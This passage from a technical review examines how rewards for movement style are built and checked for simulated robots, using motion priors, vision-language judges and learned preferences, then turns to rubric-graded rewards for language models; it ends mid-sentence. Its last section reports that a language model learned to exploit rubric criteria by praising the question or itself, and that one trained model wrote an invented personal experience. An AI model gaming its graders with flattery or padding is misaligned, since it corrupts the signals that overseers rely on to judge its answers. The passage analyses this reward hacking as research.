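The paper labels the 60.1 as a humanoid result, but the figures beside it for Eureka and the full system are identical to those for the running four-legged robot, so it almost certainly belongs with that robot's results. If so, putting the clip in the prompt accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in ambling and half of that in running, and the feedback accounts for the rest.

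The full system cut the distance by 49 per cent for ambling and 70 per cent for running, but by only 11 per cent for the humanoid. The humanoid also earned about 31 per cent more than Eureka's from the upright-posture term in the expert's reward, which is separate evidence of better style. The distances are less independent evidence, because Video2Reward's language model received the same kind of measurement as feedback during the search.

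The robots also did better at their tasks with Video2Reward, whose human normalised score was 37.6 per cent above Eureka's on the four-legged robot and 11.1 per cent above it on the humanoid. Copying a dog's gait may have helped because that gait already works for a four-legged body.

Video2Reward uses a reference clip but still selects policies by the success metric, which is speed for the humanoid. It measures distance from the clip only for the selected policy. Style can therefore affect the search only through the prompt, by changing which rewards the language model writes. Measuring this distance for every policy and including it in the selection score would require no extra training.

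*MA-ROESL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does use the clip for selection. GPT-4 Vision writes the rewards, compares rollouts of the trained policies with the video and picks the best. This removes the bias towards speed but makes the search depend on GPT-4 Vision's judgement. The system also chooses frames with a lot of movement instead of evenly spaced ones. In a bound, the front and rear legs take turns on the ground. Evenly spaced frames from one clip of this gait showed the front legs lifted but missed what the rear legs did.

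### Motion data as a reward

Recorded motion can also provide the reward directly, without a language model. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced the adversarial motion prior for animated characters in a physics simulator. Their reward has two parts,

r = w_G r_G + w_S r_S

where r_G rewards the task, r_S rewards the style, and w_G and w_S are their weights, both 0.5 in these experiments. The designer writes r_G as usual, for example to reward moving in a given direction at a given speed. The style reward comes from a neural network called a discriminator, which learns to tell the character's movement from the recordings.

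The discriminator receives two consecutive moments of movement, described by the body's speed and rotation, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. It outputs a score D. Training pushes D towards 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's motion by minimising the average of (D − 1)² over the recordings plus the average of (D + 1)² over the character's attempts. The style reward is then

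r_S = max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4)

When the discriminator clearly classifies a movement as the character's, D is −1 and the reward is 0. When it can't distinguish the character's movement from the recordings, D is about 0 and the reward is 0.75. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so a flaw it did not detect early on can lower the reward later.

This would directly penalise the crouched runner's style. If all the recordings show upright runners, a crouch that the discriminator easily distinguishes from them earns a style reward near 0, while a convincing upright run earns about 0.75. With a weight of 0.5, the crouched runner therefore receives about 0.375 less reward at every step. Nobody has to write a term for torso height or alternating legs, but a programmer cannot read the discriminator's criteria. A large enough gain on the task can also still outweigh bad style.

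The choice of recordings has a large effect on both style and task performance. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With a mix of walking, jogging and running clips, it changed gait according to the speed and achieved 0.90 of the maximum task reward. With walking clips alone, it kept walking even at target speeds suited to running, and achieved 0.46. With a single 18-second clip of a zombie's shamble, it achieved 0.94 when the target speed was fixed at 1 metre per second. The same task reward produced very different styles with different clips, but performance fell when the style did not suit the task.

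A character trained with a motion prior can also learn a poor imitation. When Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to copy a front flip, it learned to shuffle forward without falling. An older approach, motion tracking, rewards a character for matching one recording pose by pose, and can end an attempt as soon as the character strays too far from it. A motion prior doesn't compare the character with a particular pose, so it can't use this check. *MimicKit* (2025), which describes a software framework for both approaches, still lists the tendency to learn poor imitations as a key drawback of motion priors.

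### Motion priors on recent humanoid robots

Engineers now use motion priors on real humanoids, often with a smaller weight on style. They first retarget the human recordings, adapting them to the robot's joints and proportions. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses 127 retargeted walking clips, with weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style. *DAMP* (2026) changes the balance between task and style during training. The weights are not strictly comparable between projects, because the rewards have different scales.

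*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for a 1.8-metre humanoid that can stand, turn on the spot, walk and run. Each of these four skills has its own recordings and its own discriminator, and only the discriminator for the current command gives a style reward. A lighter version of the robot ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second.

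When the researchers replaced the four discriminators with a single shared one, the robot stopped turning in place. Told to turn at 0.6 radians per second, it managed 0.08 and kept both feet on the ground 97 per cent of the time. The shared discriminator checked whether a movement resembled any of the recordings, so it scored standing still as highly as turning. Proper turning earned only about 0.03 more reward per time step than not turning, too little for the policy to learn the footwork. Separate discriminators raised the difference to between 0.10 and 0.12. This failure is the opposite of the crouched runner's, because the robot resembled a human recording but failed the task.

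Huang and colleagues also checked style with dynamic time warping, but they aligned the whole body at once, which preserves the timing between limbs. The robot's distance from the turning recordings was 2.62 with separate discriminators and 5.66 with the shared one, almost the same as the 5.76 for standing still.

Researchers disagree about whether motion priors suit fast movement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, used them for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs but not for running and jumping, arguing that a strong prior would turn a run into something like a fast walk. Their reported results do not test this, because they compare jumping without a prior to goose-stepping with one. Huang and colleagues' sprinter suggests that a lightly weighted prior, trained on recordings of running, does not prevent high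 speeds.

When their robot ran faster than the motion in its recordings, however, its gait moved away from the human data, and the crouch reappeared along with exaggerated arm swings. Huang and colleagues describe these postures as exploiting the hardware, and they note that no motion prior guides the robot at those speeds.

### Setting the weights from demonstrations

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024) combine demonstrations with reward code in *ELEMENTAL*. They argue that language models are good at identifying what matters in a task but poor at deciding how much each part should count. So in their system, a VLM writes only the features, such as forward speed or torso height, and an algorithm sets their weights. The VLM works from the environment code, the task description and images of a demonstration.

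The algorithm is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. After some training, the algorithm adds up each feature over a demonstration and over a rollout of the current policy. It then raises the weights of features with a higher total in the demonstration and lowers the weights of those with a higher total in the rollout.

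In an invented example, the demonstration totals 500 for speed and 130 for torso height, while a crouched policy totals 550 and 100. Subtracting the policy's totals from the demonstration's gives −50 and +30. Dividing both by the sum of their sizes, 80, gives −0.625 and +0.375. If both weights start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, they become 0.4375 and 0.5375. After rescaling to add up to 1, the weight on speed is about 0.45 and the weight on height about 0.55. The next round of training therefore favours a slower, taller runner, without anyone having to set the trade-off between speed and posture by hand.

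When this stage ends, the VLM receives the remaining differences in the totals and revises the features. It can add a feature for something it overlooked, but a hop may not show up in the totals, just as it may not show up in the averages in Eureka's reflection.

Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL with GPT-4o on the nine Isaac Gym tasks and report scores 42.3 per cent higher than Eureka's on average. They counted one task, on which Eureka produced no working reward, as a 100 per cent improvement. Without that task, the average gain is about 35 per cent. ELEMENTAL did better on eight of the nine tasks but took 168 minutes on average, compared with 68 for Eureka.

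On the humanoid task, ELEMENTAL scored 4.70 and Eureka scored 3.78. Inverse reinforcement learning without the vision-language model's features scored 2.13, so the features contributed a great deal. The images mattered less for this task, since ELEMENTAL scored 4.49 without them.

These scores measure success at the task, so they are at best indirect evidence about style. The demonstrations also came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the humanoid was copying whatever gait that training had produced. A video of a human runner could not have replaced them, because the algorithm has to calculate the features from the simulator's variables.

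### Limits of a reference

A clip shows one style in one situation. A clip of a dog taking a few strides, for instance, contains little information about the sideways and turning speeds that Video2Reward's four-legged robot also had to follow. A larger collection of recordings covers more situations, but Peng and colleagues warn that a policy may imitate only a few of the recordings and ignore others that would suit the task better.

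A clip also does not show which of its features the user cares about. Someone who wants an upright torso may choose a video of a runner who also has a long stride and a particular arm swing. Chen and colleagues point out that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. A short comment such as "keep the torso high" can resolve some of this ambiguity.

Peng and colleagues note that a character may be physically unable to reproduce an actor's movements exactly. The robot that Wu and colleagues used has 12 joints, all in its legs, so it cannot copy a human runner's arm swing. Even the best possible imitation may therefore leave some distance from the reference, which makes it hard to judge whether the distance of 7.36 for Video2Reward's humanoid is small or large.

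Ordinary video also loses information about the motion. A side view shows the length of a stride but hardly shows whether the legs swing outward, because the picture has no depth. When the camera moves, Video2Reward scales the joint positions by the body's bounding box. If it also measures them relative to that box, a runner's bounce disappears, because the box rises and falls with the body. Scaling by the box's height could also hide part of a crouch.

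Motion capture keeps the depth that video loses, but most motion priors still compare only positions and speeds. Two robots can trace nearly the same path while using their motors quite differently. *ADP* (2026) identifies the reliance on positions and speeds as a weakness and proposes a prior based on the dynamics of the movement.

Some behaviours have never been recorded. Peng and colleagues trained a Tyrannosaurus on 10.5 seconds of motion, presumably drawn by an animator, and someone would have to animate the leg-waving Ant in the same way. That person would have to work out the movement in detail, which is much of the work that a short task description was supposed to save. Sadikoglu and colleagues' system, ROOT, needs no demonstration, but its VLM has to judge a crab-like crawl with only the description as a guide.

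## Model judgements of style as reward and as test

In ROOT and RDA, a VLM's critique affects training only after a language model has turned it into reward code, and the code can misrepresent the critique. Other systems skip this step and train the policy directly on a model's judgement of its behaviour. Kwon and colleagues did this with GPT-3 for negotiations, which are already text. To judge a robot's movement, a model needs pictures or recorded measurements. It also has to be fast, because a policy may train for tens of millions of steps and a large VLM takes seconds to answer.

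### Scoring a picture against a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a type of VLM that compares text with images but does not write answers. One part of CLIP turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for a picture. CLIP learned from captioned images to give a picture and a fitting caption embeddings that point in similar directions. The reward for a state is the cosine of the angle between the two:

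R = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

Here g is the embedding of the task description and s is the embedding of a picture of the current state.

The picture's embedding also reflects things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer a second version with a neutral sentence, whose embedding is b. For the task "a humanoid robot kneeling", the neutral sentence is "a humanoid robot". With all three embeddings scaled to length 1, the reward is

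R = 1 − ½‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where p is the point closest to s on the line through b and g, and α is between 0 and 1. When α is 0, this is the plain cosine again, because ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2(g · s) for embeddings of length 1. When α is 1, the reward depends only on how far the picture has moved along the line from "humanoid" to "kneeling humanoid".

With the plain version, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses and succeeded at them in every recording: kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of recordings and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. A recording counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time, and one of the researchers labelled them all. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and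 that the humanoid's round feet make it very hard or even impossible to balance on one leg.

The reward also depended on how the simulator looked. Kneeling succeeded 36 per cent of the time with the original colours and camera, 91 per cent with more realistic colours, and 100 per cent after the researchers also moved the camera. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

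All eight tasks are poses, which a single picture can show, unlike a gait. If CLIP scores one picture at a time for "a humanoid robot running", a robot could earn the reward by freezing in mid-stride. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest moving from images to video, and warn that the reward will be wrong if the task description leaves out part of what the person intends.

These results date from October 2023. *Preference VLM* (2025) calls the cosine reward too coarse for detailed work such as manipulation, because it only partly follows an expert's progress through a task. *RMTL* (2026), by contrast, keeps the version with the neutral sentence, but uses a newer image encoder and averages over several cameras. It also splits a long task into short stages, each with its own sentence, such as "a robot gripper pinching a red cube between two fingers". This turns the task into a series of poses, which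 suits a score based on single images.

### Learning a reward from pairs of pictures

Instead of scoring one picture, a VLM can compare two. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, train a reward in a repeating cycle:

1. The policy acts, and the system stores pictures of the results.
2. The system draws random pairs of pictures and asks a VLM to describe how well each one meets the goal.
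3. A second query includes this analysis and asks which picture is better. The system discards pairs with no clear difference.
4. A neural network learns a reward that fits these choices, and the policy continues training on it.

The network uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the second picture wins is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

where r₀ and r₁ are the network's rewards for the first and second pictures. With rewards of 1 and 2, the second picture should win 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the VLM's choices. The network then supplies the reward at every step, so the VLM has to look at only a sample of the pictures.

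Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and passing a glass of water. On all seven, it beat both CLIP scores and scores that the VLM gave directly. On six, it did at least as well as the same procedure with choices based on the benchmark's own reward. The direct scores failed badly on the drawer task. Most were probably zero, so the network learned to give zero to everything.

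The VLM made more mistakes when the two pictures showed similar progress. Differences in style are often small in a single picture, so the VLM may be least reliable when judging style.

In the three tasks with a robot arm, Wang and colleagues also made the arm invisible so that the VLM would focus on the object. This helps with a goal such as getting a ball into a net. But the resulting reward could not favour a gentle arm movement over a violent one unless the difference was visible in the object.

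*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) extended the method to recorded data from real robots. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) replaced the single pictures with three frames from the start, middle and end of a short sequence, because one frame did not show enough of the behaviour. Three frames can show a torso rising and falling, but they would probably miss the order in which four feet land.

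### Comparing recorded measurements

Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LAPP*, give a language model numbers instead of pictures because they considered models such as GPT-4o too slow, too expensive and too weak at judging fine detail in video. For a four-legged robot on flat ground, GPT-4o mini receives recordings of commanded speed, actual speed and rotation, body height and tilt, and foot contacts. The prompt describes the task and the desired style, such as a bounding gait, and the model chooses the better of two recordings. The prompt also lets the model vary its criteria with the stage of training, so early on it can favour a robot that stands over one that lies down.

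Reward networks learn from these choices, and training allows for 15 per cent of the choices being random. The total reward is

r = βr_p + r_E

where r_p is the learned reward, r_E is an ordinary hand-written reward for the task, and β is 1 in most experiments. LAPP regularly collects new comparisons from the current policy and retrains the networks on the latest ones.

In one test, the robot had to walk at 1.5 metres per second while taking either faster or slower steps:

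| Steps per second | Faster steps requested | Slower steps requested |
|---|---|---|
| LAPP | 4.54 | 1.67 |
| Eureka | 3.06 | 2.38 |
| Hand-written reward, no request | 2.78 | 2.78 |

The stepping rate changed a lot in both directions at the same commanded speed, which is strong evidence that LAPP can control one aspect of style. The reward network needs some memory to judge rhythm, so Jian and colleagues gave it the last eight steps. A simpler network without this memory failed to control the rhythm.

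They also asked for a bound, in which the two front feet land together and then the two rear feet. Their error measure is the average of

|FL − FR| + |RL − RR|

where each letter pair stands for a foot (front left, front right, rear left, rear right) and is 1 when that foot is on the ground and 0 otherwise. LAPP had the lowest error. A robot that stood still or hopped on all four feet would also have an error of zero, but the recorded footfalls show that LAPP's robot did bound.

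LAPP can judge only what is in the recordings. The data for flat ground includes no joint angles, so GPT-4o mini would have little basis for judging whether the robot met a request for softly bent knees.

GROVE (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines constraints written by a language model with a visual score. Lee and colleagues describe it as adding CLIP-based rewards to Eureka's approach. In principle, the code can limit quantities that are hard to see in an image, such as joint forces, and the visual score can respond to a posture that the code ignores. Lee and colleagues object that such a score can show a mismatch but not how to fix the reward code.

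### Why a constant score cannot reward a posture

The cheapest way to use a large VLM during training is to ask it for a score only occasionally. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, tried this with a simulated humanoid walking at a target speed of 0.5 metres per second. Every 200,000 steps, GPT-4o watches a 12-frame clip and rates how good the movement looks from 0 to 10. The system combines the new score with earlier ones into a running average m, then adds

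0.5 × (m/10 − 0.5)

to the reward at every step until the next rating. When m is 6, for example, every step earns an extra 0.05.

The humanoid cannot learn to stand straighter from this bonus, because PPO makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than usual from the same state, and the bonus is the same after every action. With a discount factor of 0.99, a level walker and a hopper that both stay up for 120 steps each collect about 3.5 in extra reward. If GPT-4o's score rose because the clip happened to show the level walker, the hopper's bonus would rise by the same amount.

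The bonus can still affect how long the policy keeps the humanoid up, because an episode ends when it falls. An episode of 80 steps collects only about 2.8. If m is below 5, the bonus becomes a penalty, and ending the episode early reduces the total. In an early trial with a higher weight, GPT-4o gave scores near zero to a humanoid that was still falling over, and the policy learned to sit down. The penalty would explain this if sitting ended the episode.

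Fu and colleagues explain this limitation, and their test results are consistent with it. In 30 pairs of runs, quadrupling the weight on the score made no measurable difference to smoothness, episode length or GPT-4o's ratings. They suggest scoring individual clips or making the reward depend on the robot's state. CLIP rewards and LAPP's learned rewards already depend on the state, so they can favour one posture over another.

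### Aesthetic scores and jerky movement

Fu and colleagues also tested whether VLMs prefer smooth movement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of GPT-4o each rated about 100 clips. All four tended to give higher scores to clips with higher joint acceleration, a measure of jerkiness. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.66. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from human video to treat large limb movements as confident and small ones as stiff.

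In a separate experiment, training with the VLM reward but without PhySA's correction for jerkiness raised joint acceleration by 136 per cent. The correction, which adjusts penalties based on simulator measurements, lowered it by 29.8 per cent when used alone.

VLMs may not prefer jerkiness itself. The clips came from two training methods, one of which produced jerkier movement. If the models scored that method's clips higher for some other reason, such as longer strides, their scores would still correlate with jerkiness in the combined data. The models' scores for individual clips also hardly agreed, which is another reason to doubt that they prefer jerkiness.

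Another test, however, suggests that jerkiness does not reliably raise the score. Fu and colleagues trained policies to keep the torso upright and swing the arms symmetrically, without controlling jerkiness in the legs. These policies had about five to six times PhySA's joint acceleration, but their average scores were 4.8 to 5.0, about the same as PhySA's 4.9.

The 136 per cent increase is also hard to explain, because a score that stays constant between ratings cannot reward jerky steps more than smooth ones. The increase could have come from the score's effect on survival or from another difference between the runs. The results are good evidence that an aesthetic score does not measure smoothness, but weaker evidence that it makes a policy's movement jerkier.

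The headline result for the full system has a similar weakness. It compares PhySA with Prompt2Policy, an earlier system that supplied the task reward:

| Test | Training runs per method | Change in joint acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Extended training from earlier policies | 1 | −59.5% |
| Training from scratch | 3 | −7.2% |
| Same type of humanoid in another simulator | 3 to 5 | −1.0% to −2.2% |

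The 7.2 per cent reduction was not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally smooth, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 45 per cent of the time. Three runs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but they are a better guide to a typical result than the single run that produced the 59.5 per cent figure.

Lower joint acceleration does not necessarily mean better style, because a stiff walk can also do well on this measure. PhySA's humanoid became smoother by concentrating its movement in a few joints and holding the rest nearly still. In another comparison, PhySA had 26 to 32 per cent lower joint acceleration than ordinary PPO, Text2Reward and Eureka, but its episodes were 37 to 60 per cent shorter.

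### When measures of a gait disagree

Sadikoglu and colleagues measured the same gaits in several ways when they tested ROOT. For the trot, they compared ratings from three VLMs with an accuracy score calculated from the simulator:

| Trot | VLM rating (1 to 5) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
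| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

LAPP's trot got a good rating with an accuracy of zero. This looks like a plain mistake by the VLMs, but the accuracy score is the product

100 × S × V × C × M

where S is survival, V is how well the robot keeps to the commanded speed, C is how well the foot contacts match the gait, and M is smoothness. If any factor is close to zero, so is the result. A robot that trotted perfectly on the spot could score zero because of V alone. Sadikoglu and colleagues report only the product, so the zero does not prove that LAPP's robot moved the wrong legs together.

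They also removed LAPP's hand-written reward for this test and trained on the learned preferences alone. In the original system, the robot learns to follow speed commands from the hand-written reward. The result is therefore only weak evidence about LAPP as Jian and colleagues designed it.

The rating criteria were also lenient. The VLMs were prompted to accept a reasonable approximation of the gait, and half of the rating was for posture and movement style. Still, a policy with 9.8 per cent accuracy received a rating of 4.61, so a high rating alone cannot establish that a robot performs the requested gait at the requested speed.

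People preferred ROOT's videos to the other methods' on both Ant gaits, even though ROOT did not have the highest accuracy on the foot-contact measure. Its accuracy was 48 per cent on the crab gait, against 65 per cent for Text2Reward, and 36 per cent on the spider gait, against 54 per cent for LAPP. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that foot contacts do not fully capture how well a movement appears to match the request.

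That is plausible, since a person can also notice how low the body is and whether the legs look coordinated. But the human results combine the votes against all five competing methods. On the crab gait, Eureka and CARD had accuracies below 2 per cent. ROOT's overall lead could come from easy wins over those two, so it does not show that people preferred ROOT to Text2Reward.

The contact measure can also be wrong. In the Ant's simulator, a foot normally counts as touching the ground when it is less than 5 centimetres above it, so a foot hovering just off the floor is counted as touching. A low, creeping gait is likely to produce such cases.

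### Counting agreements between two rankings

Muslimani and colleagues proposed a way to compare a reward function with a person's judgement in 2025. In their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a person ranks some recorded runs, and the reward function ranks the same runs by the total reward it gives them. With no ties, the coefficient is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

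It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if agreements and disagreements balance, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a person ranks four runs of equal length. The numbers are invented:

| Person's ranking | Speed (m/s) | Style (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Upright run | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| 2. Upright jog | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 3. Crouched run | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| 4. Hop | 5.0 | 0.2 |

Four runs make six pairs. The table below shows how the coefficient changes with the weight on style:

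| Reward per step | Resulting order | Pairs in the person's order | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Crouched run, upright run, hop, jog | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Speed + 1 × style | Upright run, crouched run, hop, jog | 4 of 6 | 0.33 |
| Speed + 3 × style | Upright run, crouched run, jog, hop | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Speed + 4 × style | Upright run, jog, crouched run, hop | 6 of 6 | 1 |

The second reward puts the best run first, but it still scores a hop above an upright jog. Adding a constant to every step's reward, as PhySA does between ratings, would not change the order of the runs in this table, because every run would gain the same amount.

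Unlike CARD's check on recorded attempts, the coefficient also compares successful runs with each other, so it can detect a reward that scores a violent success above a gentle one. It requires no training, so it is a quick first test. But it covers only the runs that the person ranked. A reward can have a coefficient of 1 on these four runs and still give a high score to a crawl that nobody has recorded yet.

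By the same count, the VLMs mostly ranked the methods correctly on the trot, although they gave high marks even to poor ones. The six methods make 15 pairs, three of which have tied ratings. In 11 of the other 12, the method with the higher rating also had the higher measured accuracy. Their ratings would therefore be more useful for choosing among those policies than for certifying that one of them trots well. On the canter, the order matched in only 10 of 15 pairs, so VLMs cannot always be relied on even for ranking.

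### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Whether the agent reached the goal | Differences between successful behaviours |
| Foot-contact pattern | Which feet land together and, with memory, in what order | Posture, arm movement and gentleness |
| Distance from a reference motion | How far the joints' paths differ from one example | Which differences matter, and other good ways of moving |
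| VLM rating | Visible strategy and general posture | Forces, exact timing and events between frames |
| Human preference | Overall impression, including qualities nobody has defined | Forces, exact speed, and whether the better of two videos is any good |

The best measure of style depends on the request. A trot is defined by which feet move together, so few measures are better than foot contacts. "Creep like a spider" has no exact definition, so people's judgement matters more.

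A combined score can hide why a robot failed, as LAPP's trot accuracy does. Separate figures for survival, speed, contacts and smoothness would have shown whether the robot used the wrong gait or just moved at the wrong speed.

### Similar models as guide and judge

In RDA, GPT-5 guides the search and GPT-4.1 grades the final policies. Both models come from OpenAI and may share some errors, which could make the system look better than it is.

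Suppose a search has two policies, an upright one with a true quality of 0.7 and a crouched one with a true quality of 0.5. If the guide overrates crouching by 0.3, it gives the crouched policy 0.8, and the search selects it. A judge with the same error also gives it 0.8, so the search appears to have worked. A judge without the error would give it 0.5.

The shared error can also distort comparisons between systems. RDA's search tends to keep policies that GPT-5 overrates, while Eureka's does not because it selects by success. If GPT-4.1 makes the same mistakes as GPT-5, it will overrate RDA's policies more often than Eureka's. Lee and colleagues do not test for this. GPT-4.1 rated basketball policies as perfect when they had not registered a single success, which shows that its errors can be large but not that GPT-5 shared them.

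PhySA is a more direct case, because GPT-4o supplied both the aesthetic reward and the main aesthetic ratings. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem for their claims about smoothness, which they base on physical measurements.

Sadikoglu and colleagues separate the two roles more carefully. Gemini 3.1 Pro critiques the videos during ROOT's search, and three other models, Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V, grade the final policies without being told which method produced each one. The separation is incomplete because Gemma and Gemini both come from Google. Models from different developers may also learn the same preferences from similar training data. In Fu and colleagues' test, models from three developers all showed the same preference.

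A more independent check uses a different kind of evidence, such as foot contacts or human ratings. Foot contacts do not depend on any model's judgement, and human raters are less likely to miss the same things as a VLM. Sadikoglu and colleagues collected both, which revealed the disagreements over the trot and the Ant's gaits.

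## Written criteria as rewards for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, where the policy is the language model and a rollout is a complete answer. A program can check the final result of a maths problem, but not whether medical advice is sound or a story sounds sincere. For tasks like these, developers write a list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric, and a second model grades each answer against it. The rubric and grader together supply the reward, as reward code does for a robot.

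### From a rubric to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave every question its own rubric, which a language model wrote from a reference answer. For example, when the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours, a response earns 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 3 for showing the calculation, and 2 for interpreting one of the blood values.

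The grader, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The model writes 16 answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so training makes above-average answers more likely. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

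Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, and this did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher than models trained on marks given without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, they scored up to 7 per cent higher. A generic list used for all questions, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics specific to each question.

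A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared where the rubrics came from:

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The paper calls even the weakest rubric significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference.

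In another test, removing the criteria that described mistakes to avoid left the score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric in advance has trouble predicting which mistakes matter.

### A padded answer with full marks

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary fact about the solubility of calcium carbonate gets the same full score as one without it.

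The rubric below adds two invented criteria to their example. The plain answer describes the test in two sentences. The padded answer opens with praise for the question and a claim that the answer is complete and highly relevant, then describes the same test, adds the fact about solubility, and ends with advice to consult a qualified chemist.

| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Padded answer |
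|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that limewater turns milky | 9 | Met | Met |
| Explains that calcium carbonate forms | 4 | Met | Met |
| Includes safety advice | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 13/15 = 0.87 | 15/15 = 1.00 |

Training on this rubric favours the padded answer. A revised rubric can make the safety criterion more specific, subtract points for irrelevant facts, and give any answer that praises itself or the question a score of zero:

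| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Padded answer | Padded answer without praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that limewater turns milky | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Explains that calcium carbonate forms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names a hazard of this test and how to avoid it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Includes facts that do not help with the test | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Praises the question or itself | Score becomes 0 | No | Yes | No |
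| Score | | 0.87 | 0 | 0.60 |

The total is still out of 15, because Rezaei and colleagues divide only by the positive weights. The plain answer now scores highest, and adding a real precaution would give it full marks.

### Rubrics for tone and style

The rule against praise comes from Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained their model, Rubicon-preview, on about 5,000 examples and a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, many of them about tone, empathy and creativity. It averaged 70.5 on seven writing, emotional-intelligence and instruction-following benchmarks, up from 65.3 before training, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 averaged 68.1.

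Training for one quality could weaken another. A version trained only on creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests, so Huang and colleagues trained for instruction-following first and added the creative tasks later. The final model still lost 1.9 points on one of the tests, IFEval. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found lower IFEval scores in a separate evaluation, along with gains on open-ended writing.

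One rubric describes a "plain narrative" style, with short sentences, restrained emotion and no clichés. The printed example is a response to a question about when the writer felt most alive. The original model replied that it has no such experiences, while the trained model invented a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with lines such as "My body was a symphony of ache". The new answer sounds less like a standard chatbot, but it is neither plain nor restrained. A single example is weak evidence about the model as a whole, but this is an odd one to choose to demonstrate the style.

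Early in training, the model learned to exploit individual criteria. Huang and colleagues examined answers with unusually high rewards, found recurring patterns, and added a filter that gives zero reward to any answer that opens with praise for the question or includes praise of itself. They report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no separate benchmark result for it.

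The filter checks for praise of the question only in the first sentence, which ends at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break. An answer that begins "Hello!" and then praises the question would therefore pass.

### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues automate this kind of revision. At each training step, a model compares eight pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. The model lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight per question after it removes duplicates. The grader then uses both the old and new criteria.

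Their argument for this is a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

‖g − g_R‖ ≤ kW

Here g is the direction in which a complete rubric would change the policy, g_R is the direction under the current rubric, W is the total weight of the missing criteria, and k depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. The argument assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, and it doesn't cover new criteria that are wrong.

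They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a comparison model:

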